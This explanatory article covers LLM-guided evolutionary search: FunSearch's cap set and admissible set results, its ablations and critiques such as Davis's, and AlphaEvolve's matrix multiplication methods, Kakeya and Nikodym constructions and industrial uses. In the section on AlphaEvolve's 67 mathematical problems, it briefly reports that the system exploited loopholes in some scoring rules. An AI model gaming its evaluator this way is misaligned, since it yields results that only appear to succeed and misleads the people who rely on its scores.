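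They also found no earlier research on packing with these particular mixes of item sizes known in advance. FunSearch therefore beat general-purpose rules on inputs it had specialised in, which is easier than beating a long-standing record such as the cap set bounds. Its rules did work on more items than it had trained on. But *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark of packing rules evolved with language models, found that many do poorly outside narrow groups of inputs, as Herrmann and Pallez report. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), for which mathematicians spent about $10 on model calls for an open version of FunSearch, likewise notes that programs evolved on fixed cases of a problem tend not to work well on further cases. This weakness matters a lot for a packing rule but not for a cap set record, which needs only one good set.

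### Counting runs instead of samples

FunSearch has no fixed single-attempt success rate, because the chance that the next sample succeeds depends on the programs in its prompt. At the start, the prompt contains a function that returns 0 for everything, and the chance of producing a 512-point cap set is close to zero. Once the database contains a program that produces one, a copy with a trivial edit also succeeds. The share of successful samples would therefore depend heavily on how long the researchers ran the system after its first success. The pass@k formula does not apply, because the attempts are not independent.

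Whole runs can be counted as attempts instead, because each starts from the same initial program and shares nothing with the others. In dimension 8, four of 140 runs (2.9%) reached 512 points. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. At 2.9%, the researchers would need just over 100 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The admissible sets were much easier to find. All 15 runs, five for each of three sizes, improved on Tyrrell's capacity bound. Three of the five runs for n = 12 and w = 7 found the full-size set, as did two of the five for n = 15 and w = 10, where the full-size set has 3,003 strings.

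Finding that 3,003-string set took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud, using 15 copies of the open model StarCoder for two days. StarCoder beat the old capacity bound but never found the full-size set in five runs. The 512-point cap set took 35 runs per success, so at the same cost per run, each success would have cost $28,000 to $49,000.

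How often runs succeed also depends on the software around the model and on what its users already know. Zhai and colleagues reached 512 points in three of five runs. In their system, the model marks parts of its program as adjustable, and ordinary software then tries many combinations of settings without calling the model again. But they also instructed the model in the prompt to compare each coordinate with its mirror image, as FunSearch's 512-point program does. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what FunSearch had found.

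### Removing parts of the system

To learn which components mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and searched again for the full-size set with n = 15 and w = 10. They ran each version five times:

| Version | Runs that found the full-size set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, so every sample uses the original prompt | 0 of 5 |
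| No skeleton, so the model's code must output the whole ordered list of strings | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one, or even from none, so the average size of the best set in each run is more informative. The complete system had the highest average, and removing evolution or the skeleton lowered it the most. FunSearch still found large sets with a single island. Using only one earlier program per prompt, which the researchers call removing merging, also gave worse results on cap sets in dimension 8. Random edits to the code did worse than the language model's edits, but better than the researchers had expected.

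The version without evolution amounts to repeated independent sampling. If each of its five runs also drew about two million samples, ten million attempts failed, and the success rate from the original prompt is below about one in three million. The same model, Codey, completed the task in two of five runs when it could build on earlier programs, so independent sampling alone would have made it seem incapable of the task. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model's suggestions as marginal improvements on existing programs, and even a slightly larger set raised the score.

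### Comparison with a conventional solver

Tyrrell had found admissible sets with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables satisfying a list of constraints. The researchers gave a modern solver the same task as FunSearch. For each size, they fixed ten variables in all 1,024 possible ways and ran the solver on each case for at least 50 hours.

Without extra constraints, the solver found the full-size set for n = 9 and w = 5 but failed at n = 10 and w = 6. FunSearch without the symmetry succeeded at both, and at every other size tried up to n = 12 and w = 7. With constraints that Tyrrell had devised by hand to narrow the search, the solver reached n = 11 and w = 7, while FunSearch with the symmetry reached n = 15 and w = 10.

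The second comparison is less fair, because only FunSearch benefited from the newly discovered symmetry. The solver might have gone further with it too. But the solver has to assign values to many separate variables, and their number grows quickly with n. FunSearch only has to find a ranking rule, and its rule for the set of 237,984 strings is about 20 lines long.

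## The infinite-monkeys objection: does the language model deserve the credit?

FunSearch discarded almost everything its language model wrote, so perhaps the model did nothing clever and any large enough pile of random text would have contained the same answers. The usual comparison is to monkeys at typewriters. In 1909 the French mathematician Émile Borel suggested that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce every book in France's national library, according to *outer space monkey business* in the mathematics magazine Plus. Arthur Eddington used the British Museum's books as his example in 1928. The early AI researchers Newell, Shaw and Simon later called checking every possible solution in turn the "British Museum algorithm" because they considered it about as sensible as having monkeys type at random, according to Wikipedia's *British Museum algorithm*.

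The objection is that the language model deserves no credit for the discovery. A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so with enough samples it will write out a proof of any theorem that has one, as would monkeys typing at random. A proof buried in a trillion pages of nonsense is useless until something picks it out. On this view, the credit belongs to the evaluator, to whoever paid for the computing, and above all to the people who turned the problem into one that a computer could score.

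On some benchmarks the objection is nearly right. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability questions with only 30 distinct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model got every question right at least once in 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among the 30 answers would have a 99% chance of getting any given question right within 136 attempts. The paper therefore proposes counting a problem as solved only if some minimum share of attempts is correct. On another version of the questions, the same model did well when that minimum was below 1 in 100 and much worse when it was 1 in 40. The argument applies only to tasks with a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't cover most programming and proof-writing.

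### Typing programs at random

A keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space. The chance of typing one particular 200-character program at random is

$$(1/95)^{200}\approx 3\times 10^{-396}.$$

FunSearch used about a million samples. A million attempts at random typing would raise the chance only to about 3 × 10^-390.

This underestimates the monkeys' chances, because FunSearch didn't need any particular program. The variables could have had other names, and a different formula might have ranked the points just as well. But a million random attempts have a good chance of success only if about one string in a million works. There are about 857,000 ways to type three characters, so that rate is roughly what you would get if three characters had to be right and the other 197 could be anything.

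Real solutions are much harder to produce by random typing. One of the shortest programs that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published is for a problem about sending messages over a noisy channel, and it matches the best known results in five cases. Its body has 107 characters, not counting line breaks and indentation. Even if half of those characters could be anything, random typing would produce a working version less than once in 10^100 attempts.

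The objection's premise, that enough samples will eventually produce any text, can also fail. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that some sampling settings let a model choose each next token only from its 40 most likely options. Any text that needs a token outside that list has a probability of exactly zero, so no number of samples will produce it. The paper adds that some long texts are impossible because their probability is too small for a computer to store. That seems wrong, since a model picks one token at a time and never has to store the probability of the whole text.

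Beating random typing proves little, however, because almost anything that writes valid code would beat it. A fairer test replaces the model with something simpler and keeps the evaluator, budget and problem the same.

### Replacing the model with random edits

Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran this test on the 3,003-string admissible set. They replaced Codey with a small program that made random edits to the priority functions. It inserted a new variable at a random point and set it to the result of a random operation, such as a product or a maximum, on existing variables or random constants. It also deleted each operation with a probability of 10%, and sometimes swapped an operation or one of its inputs for another. The researchers tuned the program so that its edits could, in principle, recreate some of FunSearch's best programs. This gave the random version the benefit of hindsight, though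 they kept finding operations they had to add by hand.

The starting function produced a set with 1,161 strings missing. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, gives exact figures for Codey's best run, which one of the researchers supplied:

| Source of new programs | Attempts | Strings still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Codey, best run | 840 | 468 |
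| Codey, best run | 88,548 | 75 |
| Codey, best run | 1,732,100 | 0 |
| Random edits | more than 1 million | 800 |
| Random edits | more than 50 million | at least 240 |

Codey got further in 840 attempts than the random edits did in a million. The random edits then stopped improving with at least 240 strings missing, and never got past that point in more than 560 times as many attempts as the 88,548 Codey's best run took to get well past it. That was the luckiest of Codey's five runs, and three of them never completed the set. But even StarCoder, which never completed it, did much better than the random edits.

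Still, without a language model, the random edits closed up to four-fifths of the gap between the starting function and the full set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to the skeleton and the evolutionary search. A specialist might also have designed better edits, so the test measures Codey's advantage only over these random edits.

Codey's advantage presumably comes from its training on human code, which makes it likely to write sensible changes. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes such edits as learned proposals instead of random changes. The same training could also limit a search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that models steer programs towards familiar structures and leave others unexplored.

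Few developers compare their systems with a random search on the same budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommending and ranking items. None had been tested this way, so it is unclear how much their language models contributed.

### Models that never succeed

The Pythia models provide a different control. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, none of the eight solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. The largest has 12 billion parameters, far more than Gemma-2B, which solved some.

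Each Pythia model failed in all 1.4 million attempts, so its average success rate is probably below one in 470,000. Gemma-2B's rate was about one in 5,000, at least 90 times higher. Brown and colleagues guess that Pythia's training included less code. Whatever the reason, a perfect evaluator and more than a million samples produced no successes from the Pythia models, even though they write far better than monkeys typing at random.

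### Davis's case against FunSearch

Davis accepts FunSearch's results and calls them "moderately interesting", but argues that they show almost nothing about the language model's mathematical ability. People chose the problem and wrote the evaluator, the skeleton and the starting function, and the model rewrote one small part, the priority function. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe that part as usually the hardest to devise. Davis thinks a good skeleton is harder, and that this is why the researchers didn't let the model change it.

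People also did the most productive thinking afterwards. Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author and leading expert on cap sets, noticed the symmetry that led to most of the improvement in the capacity bound. Davis considers this exchange between mathematician and program the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it. The figure is rhetorical and applies only to this exchange, not to everything FunSearch found.

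Davis's main argument is that anything Codey had learned about cap sets was irrelevant because, by Davis's account, nobody told it what the priority functions in its prompt were for. Davis imagines replacing Codey with a superhuman mathematician that could write an excellent priority function if asked. In FunSearch nobody would ask, so Davis sees no reason to think the system would work at all.

Davis also rejects the researchers' suggestion that FunSearch succeeds because it favours solutions with short descriptions. Given enough time, a program of about 40 lines could find the exact maximum in any dimension by brute force, so shortness alone can't explain why FunSearch finds programs that are useful in practice. Davis adds that the researchers don't say which other problems they tried, so readers can't tell whether they reported only the successes. Davis concludes that FunSearch is among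 the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics.

The AI critic Gary Marcus recommended the review in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*. Davis commented there that some of FunSearch's authors had read the review, and that they disagreed with some of its judgements but confirmed its facts as far as they had checked.

One of those facts looks wrong. The starting function for the cap set search included a comment about adding a point to "the cap set", and the file began with the line "Finds large cap sets". Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the system removed the other functions when it built a prompt, but they don't mention that it removed these lines. Codey's prompt therefore probably included the name of the problem, though not the code for the greedy procedure. This weakens the thought experiment, because a superhuman mathematician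 could guess from the name what the function was for.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis about what Codey did. They also believe that the model "does not use much context about the problem", and describe it as a source of varied, valid programs with occasionally interesting ideas. The comparison with random edits suggests that this contribution was still very valuable, and Davis acknowledges that FunSearch reached good solutions with "astonishing speed". Codey's contribution looks more like skill at programming than knowledge of mathematics.

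Credit for the symmetry that Ellenberg noticed is harder to assign. The search had already produced it repeatedly, even though it is rare. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that a model trained on human code tends to write code with similar regularities. But FunSearch also favours short programs when it chooses what to put in a prompt, which could also explain the symmetry, and nobody has reported whether random edits would find symmetric sets too.

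Davis's forecast has held up less well than the analysis. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) accepted that FunSearch's successor worked on a much wider range of problems and had saved Google an impressive amount of computing, and called the drop from millions of samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected". But Davis still thought the range of suitable problems was narrow, and asked DeepMind to publish its failures and the human time and computing behind each result. Those figures would help outsiders judge how much of the work people had done.

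### Necessary, sufficient and how much credit

The model appears to have been necessary to complete the 3,003-string set with this skeleton and budget, since random edits never came close. It was not necessary for every result, because classical methods could have produced the 512-point cap set.

The model was certainly not sufficient, since it never completed the 3,003-string set without evolution or without the skeleton.

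Credit is hard to divide into percentages because removing either the model or evolution loses the whole success, so by that test each deserves all the credit. A more useful measure is how much each part reduces the number of attempts needed. Codey reduces it by a factor of at least several hundred compared with random edits. The human contribution can be even larger, since how people formulate the problem often matters more than which search method they use.

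That contribution may not take long to write down. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present a version of FunSearch in which a mathematician sets up a new problem by changing a small segment of Python code. Davis quotes Ellenberg as saying that building this version took "some serious work". Choosing a problem and a skeleton that suit the method also takes expertise, even when the resulting code is short.

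### Trial and error in human discovery

People make discoveries by trial and error too, and a mathematician still gets credit for a proof that came after failed attempts. In Donald Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention, people think creatively by producing ideas without knowing which will succeed, then discarding the unreasonable ones and investigating the rest.

*An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2013) disputes the comparison with random variation, arguing that expertise biases people towards certain ideas, so they don't need large numbers of chance variants. Training biases a language model's proposals in a similar way, which is why Codey needed far fewer attempts than random edits. But it still needed two million programs, far more than a human expert could try.

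*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested Campbell's theory on AI systems, and one result bears on Davis's complaint about the prompt. Five models proposed methods for 12 scientific tasks, such as planning a spacecraft's route. When the researchers withheld much of the task description, the models' ideas became more varied and less obvious. The average usefulness of the best 1% of proposals also rose, from 0.524 to 0.571 on a scale where 1 is the best result in the experiments. With standard errors of about 0.04, that difference could be chance. The models also received the full description before they wrote any code, whereas Codey never received one. Withholding part of the task description may therefore encourage unusual ideas, but it is less clear that the best of them work better.

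Xu and colleagues also trained a model on the results of earlier proposals to predict which new ones were worth testing. The model discarded half of the new proposals but kept 82% of the most useful 5%. Human experts likewise reject many ideas before trying them. FunSearch's evaluator ran every program that Codey wrote, with no such filter beforehand.

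## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs for mathematics and computing infrastructure

In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which applies FunSearch's evolutionary loop to whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the main differences between the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
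| Time to evaluate one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors or AI chips at once |
| Samples per search | millions | thousands |
| Prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, their results and background on the problem |
| Scores | one | several at once |

### Editing a whole file

The user supplies an evaluator and an initial program, which must run but can perform poorly. Comments in the file mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest is the program skeleton. For each sample, the system picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration, then asks a model for a diff, which is a list of edits. Each edit contains an exact passage from the current program and its replacement, so a model can change two distant parts of a long file without reproducing the code between them. For very short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite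 instead.

AlphaEvolve's prompts can contain a description of the problem, equations, research papers, and the scores and outputs of earlier programs. A language model also writes extra instructions for the prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database. Davis complained that in FunSearch, Codey wasn't given the purpose of the functions it wrote, but this complaint doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve.

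Because one evaluation can take up to about 100 hours of computing, AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages. It first runs a new program on small or easy cases and moves on to harder ones only if the program does well. If 1,000 programs each needed a 100-hour test, testing them all would take 100,000 hours. A one-hour test that first eliminated 90% of them would cut the total to 11,000 hours. However, an early test may reject a program that would have done well later.

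Scoring programs on several measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so including them in the prompt leads to more varied proposals.

### Evolving a search for the object

FunSearch's cap set programs build a mathematical object directly, whereas for most problems of this kind AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for the object. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why using the problem of joining 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a loop of three or four links. The standard approach, local search, starts from a random network, adds or removes one link at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score.

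Searching among programs that draw networks can avoid the many mediocre networks where local search gets stuck, because those networks may have no short description in code. The best network for the puzzle, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description, and many different programs produce it. However, a language model takes far longer to write a program than a computer takes to change and score a network, so plain local search can still win by testing many more networks.

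Evolving a search program combines the two. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to find the best object it can, and it receives that object's score. If a program tests 10,000 networks a second for 100 seconds, one sample from the language model leads to a million tests, and a thousand samples lead to a billion. So the drop from millions of samples to thousands, which impressed Davis, happened partly because ordinary computing took over work from the language model.

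A new search program also starts from the best object found so far. Early in a run, programs score highest by making large changes to poor objects, and later by fine-tuning good ones. The final record may come from a chain of programs, none of which could have reached it alone from a random start. A program that makes an essential last improvement might therefore look worthless if tested on its own.

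The drawback of a search program is that it gives little insight into why its result is good. To find general patterns, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call generalizer mode, in which a program must construct the object for any size and the evaluator tests it on many sizes.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

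$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}), & m_2&=(a_{11}+a_{12})b_{22},\\
m_3&=(a_{21}+a_{22})b_{11}, & m_4&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}),\\
m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & m_6&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),\\
m_7&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}). &&
\end{aligned}$$

The entries of the answer are then

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11}&=m_5+m_4-m_2+m_6, & c_{12}&=m_1+m_2,\\
c_{21}&=m_3+m_6, & c_{22}&=m_5+m_7+m_1-m_3.
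\end{aligned}$$

For example, m₁ + m₂ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct entry.

Strassen's formulas need more additions than the usual method, but they also work when the entries are themselves matrices, and multiplying large matrices takes far more computation than adding them. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 blocks. Strassen's formulas then need seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64.

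A larger matrix can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block can be divided again in the same way. If a 4 × 4 method uses r multiplications, applying it at every level takes about n^(log₄ r) multiplications for n × n matrices. The exponent is 2.807 for r = 49 and 2.792 for r = 48. Matrices with about a million rows have ten levels, so saving one multiplication in 49 at each level reduces the total by 19%.

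Mathematicians describe the smallest possible number of multiplications as the rank of a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers. The array for 4 × 4 matrices has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 positions. Each position stands for an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer. It holds a 1 if the product of the first two belongs in the third, and a 0 otherwise. A method with r multiplications writes this array T as a sum of r simple terms:

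$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{s=1}^{r}u_{s,i}\,v_{s,j}\,w_{s,k}.$$

In step s, the numbers u specify which entries of A to add up, v does the same for B, and w specifies where to use the product of the two sums. A method with 48 multiplications has 48 × 48 = 2,304 of these coefficients, which must satisfy all 4,096 equations. A computer can check the coefficients immediately, but finding them is very hard. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives 34 as the best proven lower bound on the rank. All 400 attempts to train a network to find a 48-term solution directly failed.

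AlphaEvolve evolved a program to find the 2,304 numbers instead of writing them out directly. The program starts from random complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1) and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each program from several random starts and scored it on the lowest rank it reached and the share of starts that reached that rank. The second score could reflect progress even when the lowest rank did not improve.

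This kind of search produces decimals such as 0.4998, which give nearly correct answers. A tiny error does not guarantee that an exact solution is nearby. For example, 46 terms can approximate the 4 × 4 array to any accuracy, but no exact 46-term method is known. The evaluator therefore rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer so that the result could be checked exactly. The model was also prompted to write programs whose solutions were close to such values before rounding.

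The program that found the improved methods came from 15 successive mutations. These mutations added random noise to help the search escape dead ends, a penalty for numbers far from any integer or half-integer, a penalty for very large numbers, and new settings for how fast the search moves. Novikov and colleagues don't give the success rate of each step.

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, it cut the number of multiplications from 66 to 63. For two 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the record of 23. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

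### Other methods with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex matrices. Novikov and colleagues call it the first such algorithm and the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years, but Igor Kaporin had published one in November 2024. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) proves that no change of coordinates can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's algorithm. Such a change can remove them from AlphaEvolve's, so the two algorithms are different discoveries.

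Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found the version without complex numbers. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

$$(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW)=U^{-1}(AB)W,$$

because V and its inverse cancel. Anyone can therefore transform A and B, multiply them with a known method and undo the transformation, which gives a new method with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues used the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's solution to find a transformation that leaves only rational numbers (fractions and integers). The result works in any number system where it is possible to divide by 2. They did the same for the 63-multiplication method.

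Moran and colleagues later turned this partly intuitive search into a general procedure that either finds a rational version of a method or proves that none exists. They also proved that no such transformation turns AlphaEvolve's methods into methods that use only integers. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic used further transformations to reduce the rounding errors that build up when a computer applies the method repeatedly.

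So far the improvement is mostly theoretical. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue, gives a total of about 7.375n^2.792 operations, including additions, for the most efficient version that doesn't first convert the matrices to another form. A well-known variant of Strassen's method needs about 6n^2.807. If both methods keep splitting the matrices down to single numbers, the newer one needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than roughly a million rows. Other methods have exponents below 2.372, but Moran and colleagues note that many of these are useful only for astronomically large matrices.

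Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem, and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a 47-multiplication method, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A popular technique for improving such methods repeatedly rewrites pairs of terms that share a factor. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that a family of 48-multiplication methods has no such pairs, so this technique cannot turn any of them into another 48-multiplication method.

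### Running AlphaEvolve without evolution

Like the FunSearch researchers, Novikov and colleagues also tested a version without evolution, in which they gave the model the same starting program every time. They compared it with the full system on matrix multiplication and on kissing numbers (the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping). Over three runs per setting, the full system reached better average scores on both tasks with the same computing budget.

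The system also did worse on both tasks without background information in the prompts. On matrix multiplication, it did worse without evolved instructions or when it could change only the function that measures error instead of the whole file.

This is good evidence for building on earlier programs, but weaker evidence for AlphaEvolve's way of choosing them, because the comparison doesn't include the simple methods that did well in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, so Google's own software isn't essential for many problems.

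### Results on 67 mathematical problems

In their first test on mathematical constructions, Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and fell short on the rest. Many of the results it matched were probably already optimal. Some improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the number of spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593. For a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlaps between sets of numbers, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

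Georgiev and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of which mathematicians had already solved. It matched the best known results in most cases, improved on them in several and fell short in others. The researchers set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly, which is the kind of record Davis had asked for.

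They report that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, which they think is much less than a conventional approach would need. Finding the best set-up could take far longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months revising their instructions and scoring rules as early results exposed constraints they had not stated.

AlphaEvolve worked best when small improvements in a construction produced small improvements in its score. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. An evaluator could count the touching pairs, but then moving two cylinders closer together would not raise the score until they touched. Georgiev and colleagues got better results in less time with a score based on the distances between cylinders. They also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in some scoring rules.

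It also helped to work on related problems together. A program that arranges 20 points well is often a good starting point for arranging 21. But for programs meant to work at every size, showing the model examples of solutions for only a few small sizes worked better than showing it examples for many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues think this encourages more fundamental ideas.

They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find. Such a construction may use only standard ideas, but a person would need many attempts to find the right combination. They say AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight. They also accept that specialists using conventional methods could probably have made some of the same improvements. The advantage of AlphaEvolve is that it can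 work through many problems without much expert supervision of each one.

### From a Kakeya set to a Lean proof

For one of the 67 problems, a pattern led to a computer-checked proof. The problem concerns a grid whose points have d coordinates between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime number. Arithmetic wraps around at p, as it did at 3 in the cap set problem. The aim is to find the smallest possible Kakeya set, which is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction.

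Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that would work for infinitely many primes, so they scored each program by the average size of its sets on many large ones. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

$$\frac14p^3+\frac78p^2-\frac18.$$

For p = 101, that is 266,501 of the grid's 1,030,301 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, but its remainder was unspecified and could grow in proportion to p, so the improvement is slight.

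The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. They checked the formula against the sizes of actual sets for several primes, then used another system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into Lean code, which Lean accepted. The proof establishes the pattern for all primes, whereas testing many of them could only support it.

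The same process did not fully work in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found another construction, and Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, a subject in number theory. But the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. The construction was also close to a published one. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, though its models might have learned the relevant ideas in training.

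### The effect of expert hints

A hint can make a big difference, as a related problem about Nikodym sets shows. A set of grid points is a Nikodym set if every point in the grid, whether in the set or not, lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is again to make the set small by leaving out as many points as possible.

The researchers tried a two-dimensional version with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. With no hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. They then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to construct one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found several that left out the full number. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is just over a million.

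The hint contained no part of the better constructions, so the models could evidently write them before they received it. The search had not found them without the hint, so the first experiment's results were a low estimate of what AlphaEvolve could do.

More detailed advice had a similar effect. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it than when someone else did, and that insightful advice almost always improved the result. AlphaEvolve also helped the researchers. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, it produced a promising but complicated construction that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The researchers simplified the construction by hand and added ideas from probability, which gave a better result than either AlphaEvolve's construction or the previous record. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote a separate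 paper about it.

### Uses at Google and elsewhere

Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing systems, where even small savings can be valuable. The figures below come from Google or its customers.

Google's data centres have to assign incoming jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of processing power can't accept more jobs, even if it still has plenty of memory. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for ranking machines. If a job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processing power and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

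$$-\left(c+m+\frac mc+\frac cm\right).$$

The last two terms favour machines where the job would use up both resources at a similar rate. A machine with c = m = 0.2 scores −2.4 and one with c = 0.1 and m = 0.4 scores −4.75, so the job goes to the first. Google evolved the rule in a simulator, tested it on recent data that the search had not used, and then deployed it across its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go unused.

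AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a low-level program) that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. The new version was 23% faster on average than one tuned by experts, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken about 5% of the training time. The search took days, while such work had taken engineers months. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped make the training of its own models slightly faster.

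AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though other design software independently found the same inefficiency. It made one implementation of attention, a central operation in language models, 32% faster, and human experts confirmed that the faster code was correct for every possible input.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a wider range of uses:

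| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning power flows in electricity grids | a model finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Circuits for Google's quantum processor | errors ten times lower than with earlier conventional optimisation |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra data written to storage |
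| Klarna, a payments company | twice the training speed for one of its largest models |
| Schrödinger, a chemistry software company | about four times the speed in training and running molecular models |
| FM Logistic, a logistics company | 10.4% more efficient routes, saving over 15,000 km a year |

Google DeepMind also says that its engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips. These examples show that the method works outside mathematics, but they are successes the company chose to report. We can't tell from them how many projects failed, or how much of each gain a conventional optimiser could have achieved with the same effort. FM Logistic's project also seems to have been small. If the 10.4% refers to distance, the original routes totalled only about 144,000 km a year.

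## How much the strength of the underlying model matters in evolutionary search

Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch used small language models and gained nothing from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve benefits from the strongest models available. These claims seem to conflict, because both systems keep good programs and prompt a model to improve them. If extra samples can make up for a weak model in FunSearch, it isn't obvious why they can't in AlphaEvolve.

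### The evidence from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch provides little evidence on how much model strength matters. Codey completed the 3,003-string admissible set in two of five runs, while StarCoder, which has 15 billion parameters, completed it in none of its five. If the two models were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, there would be a 22% chance that both successes came from Codey. The results therefore fit a moderate advantage for Codey about as well as they fit no advantage. They also can't rule out a benefit from a much stronger model, since FunSearch's designers had chosen Codey for its speed.

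AlphaEvolve normally uses two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and produces most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally makes better ones. Novikov and colleagues replaced this pair with a single small model and ran the search for matrix multiplication methods three times. The small model did worse on the same computing budget, and they describe the difference as significant. They didn't repeat the test on kissing numbers. Using one model instead of two also reduced variety, so the worse results may not be due to model strength alone.

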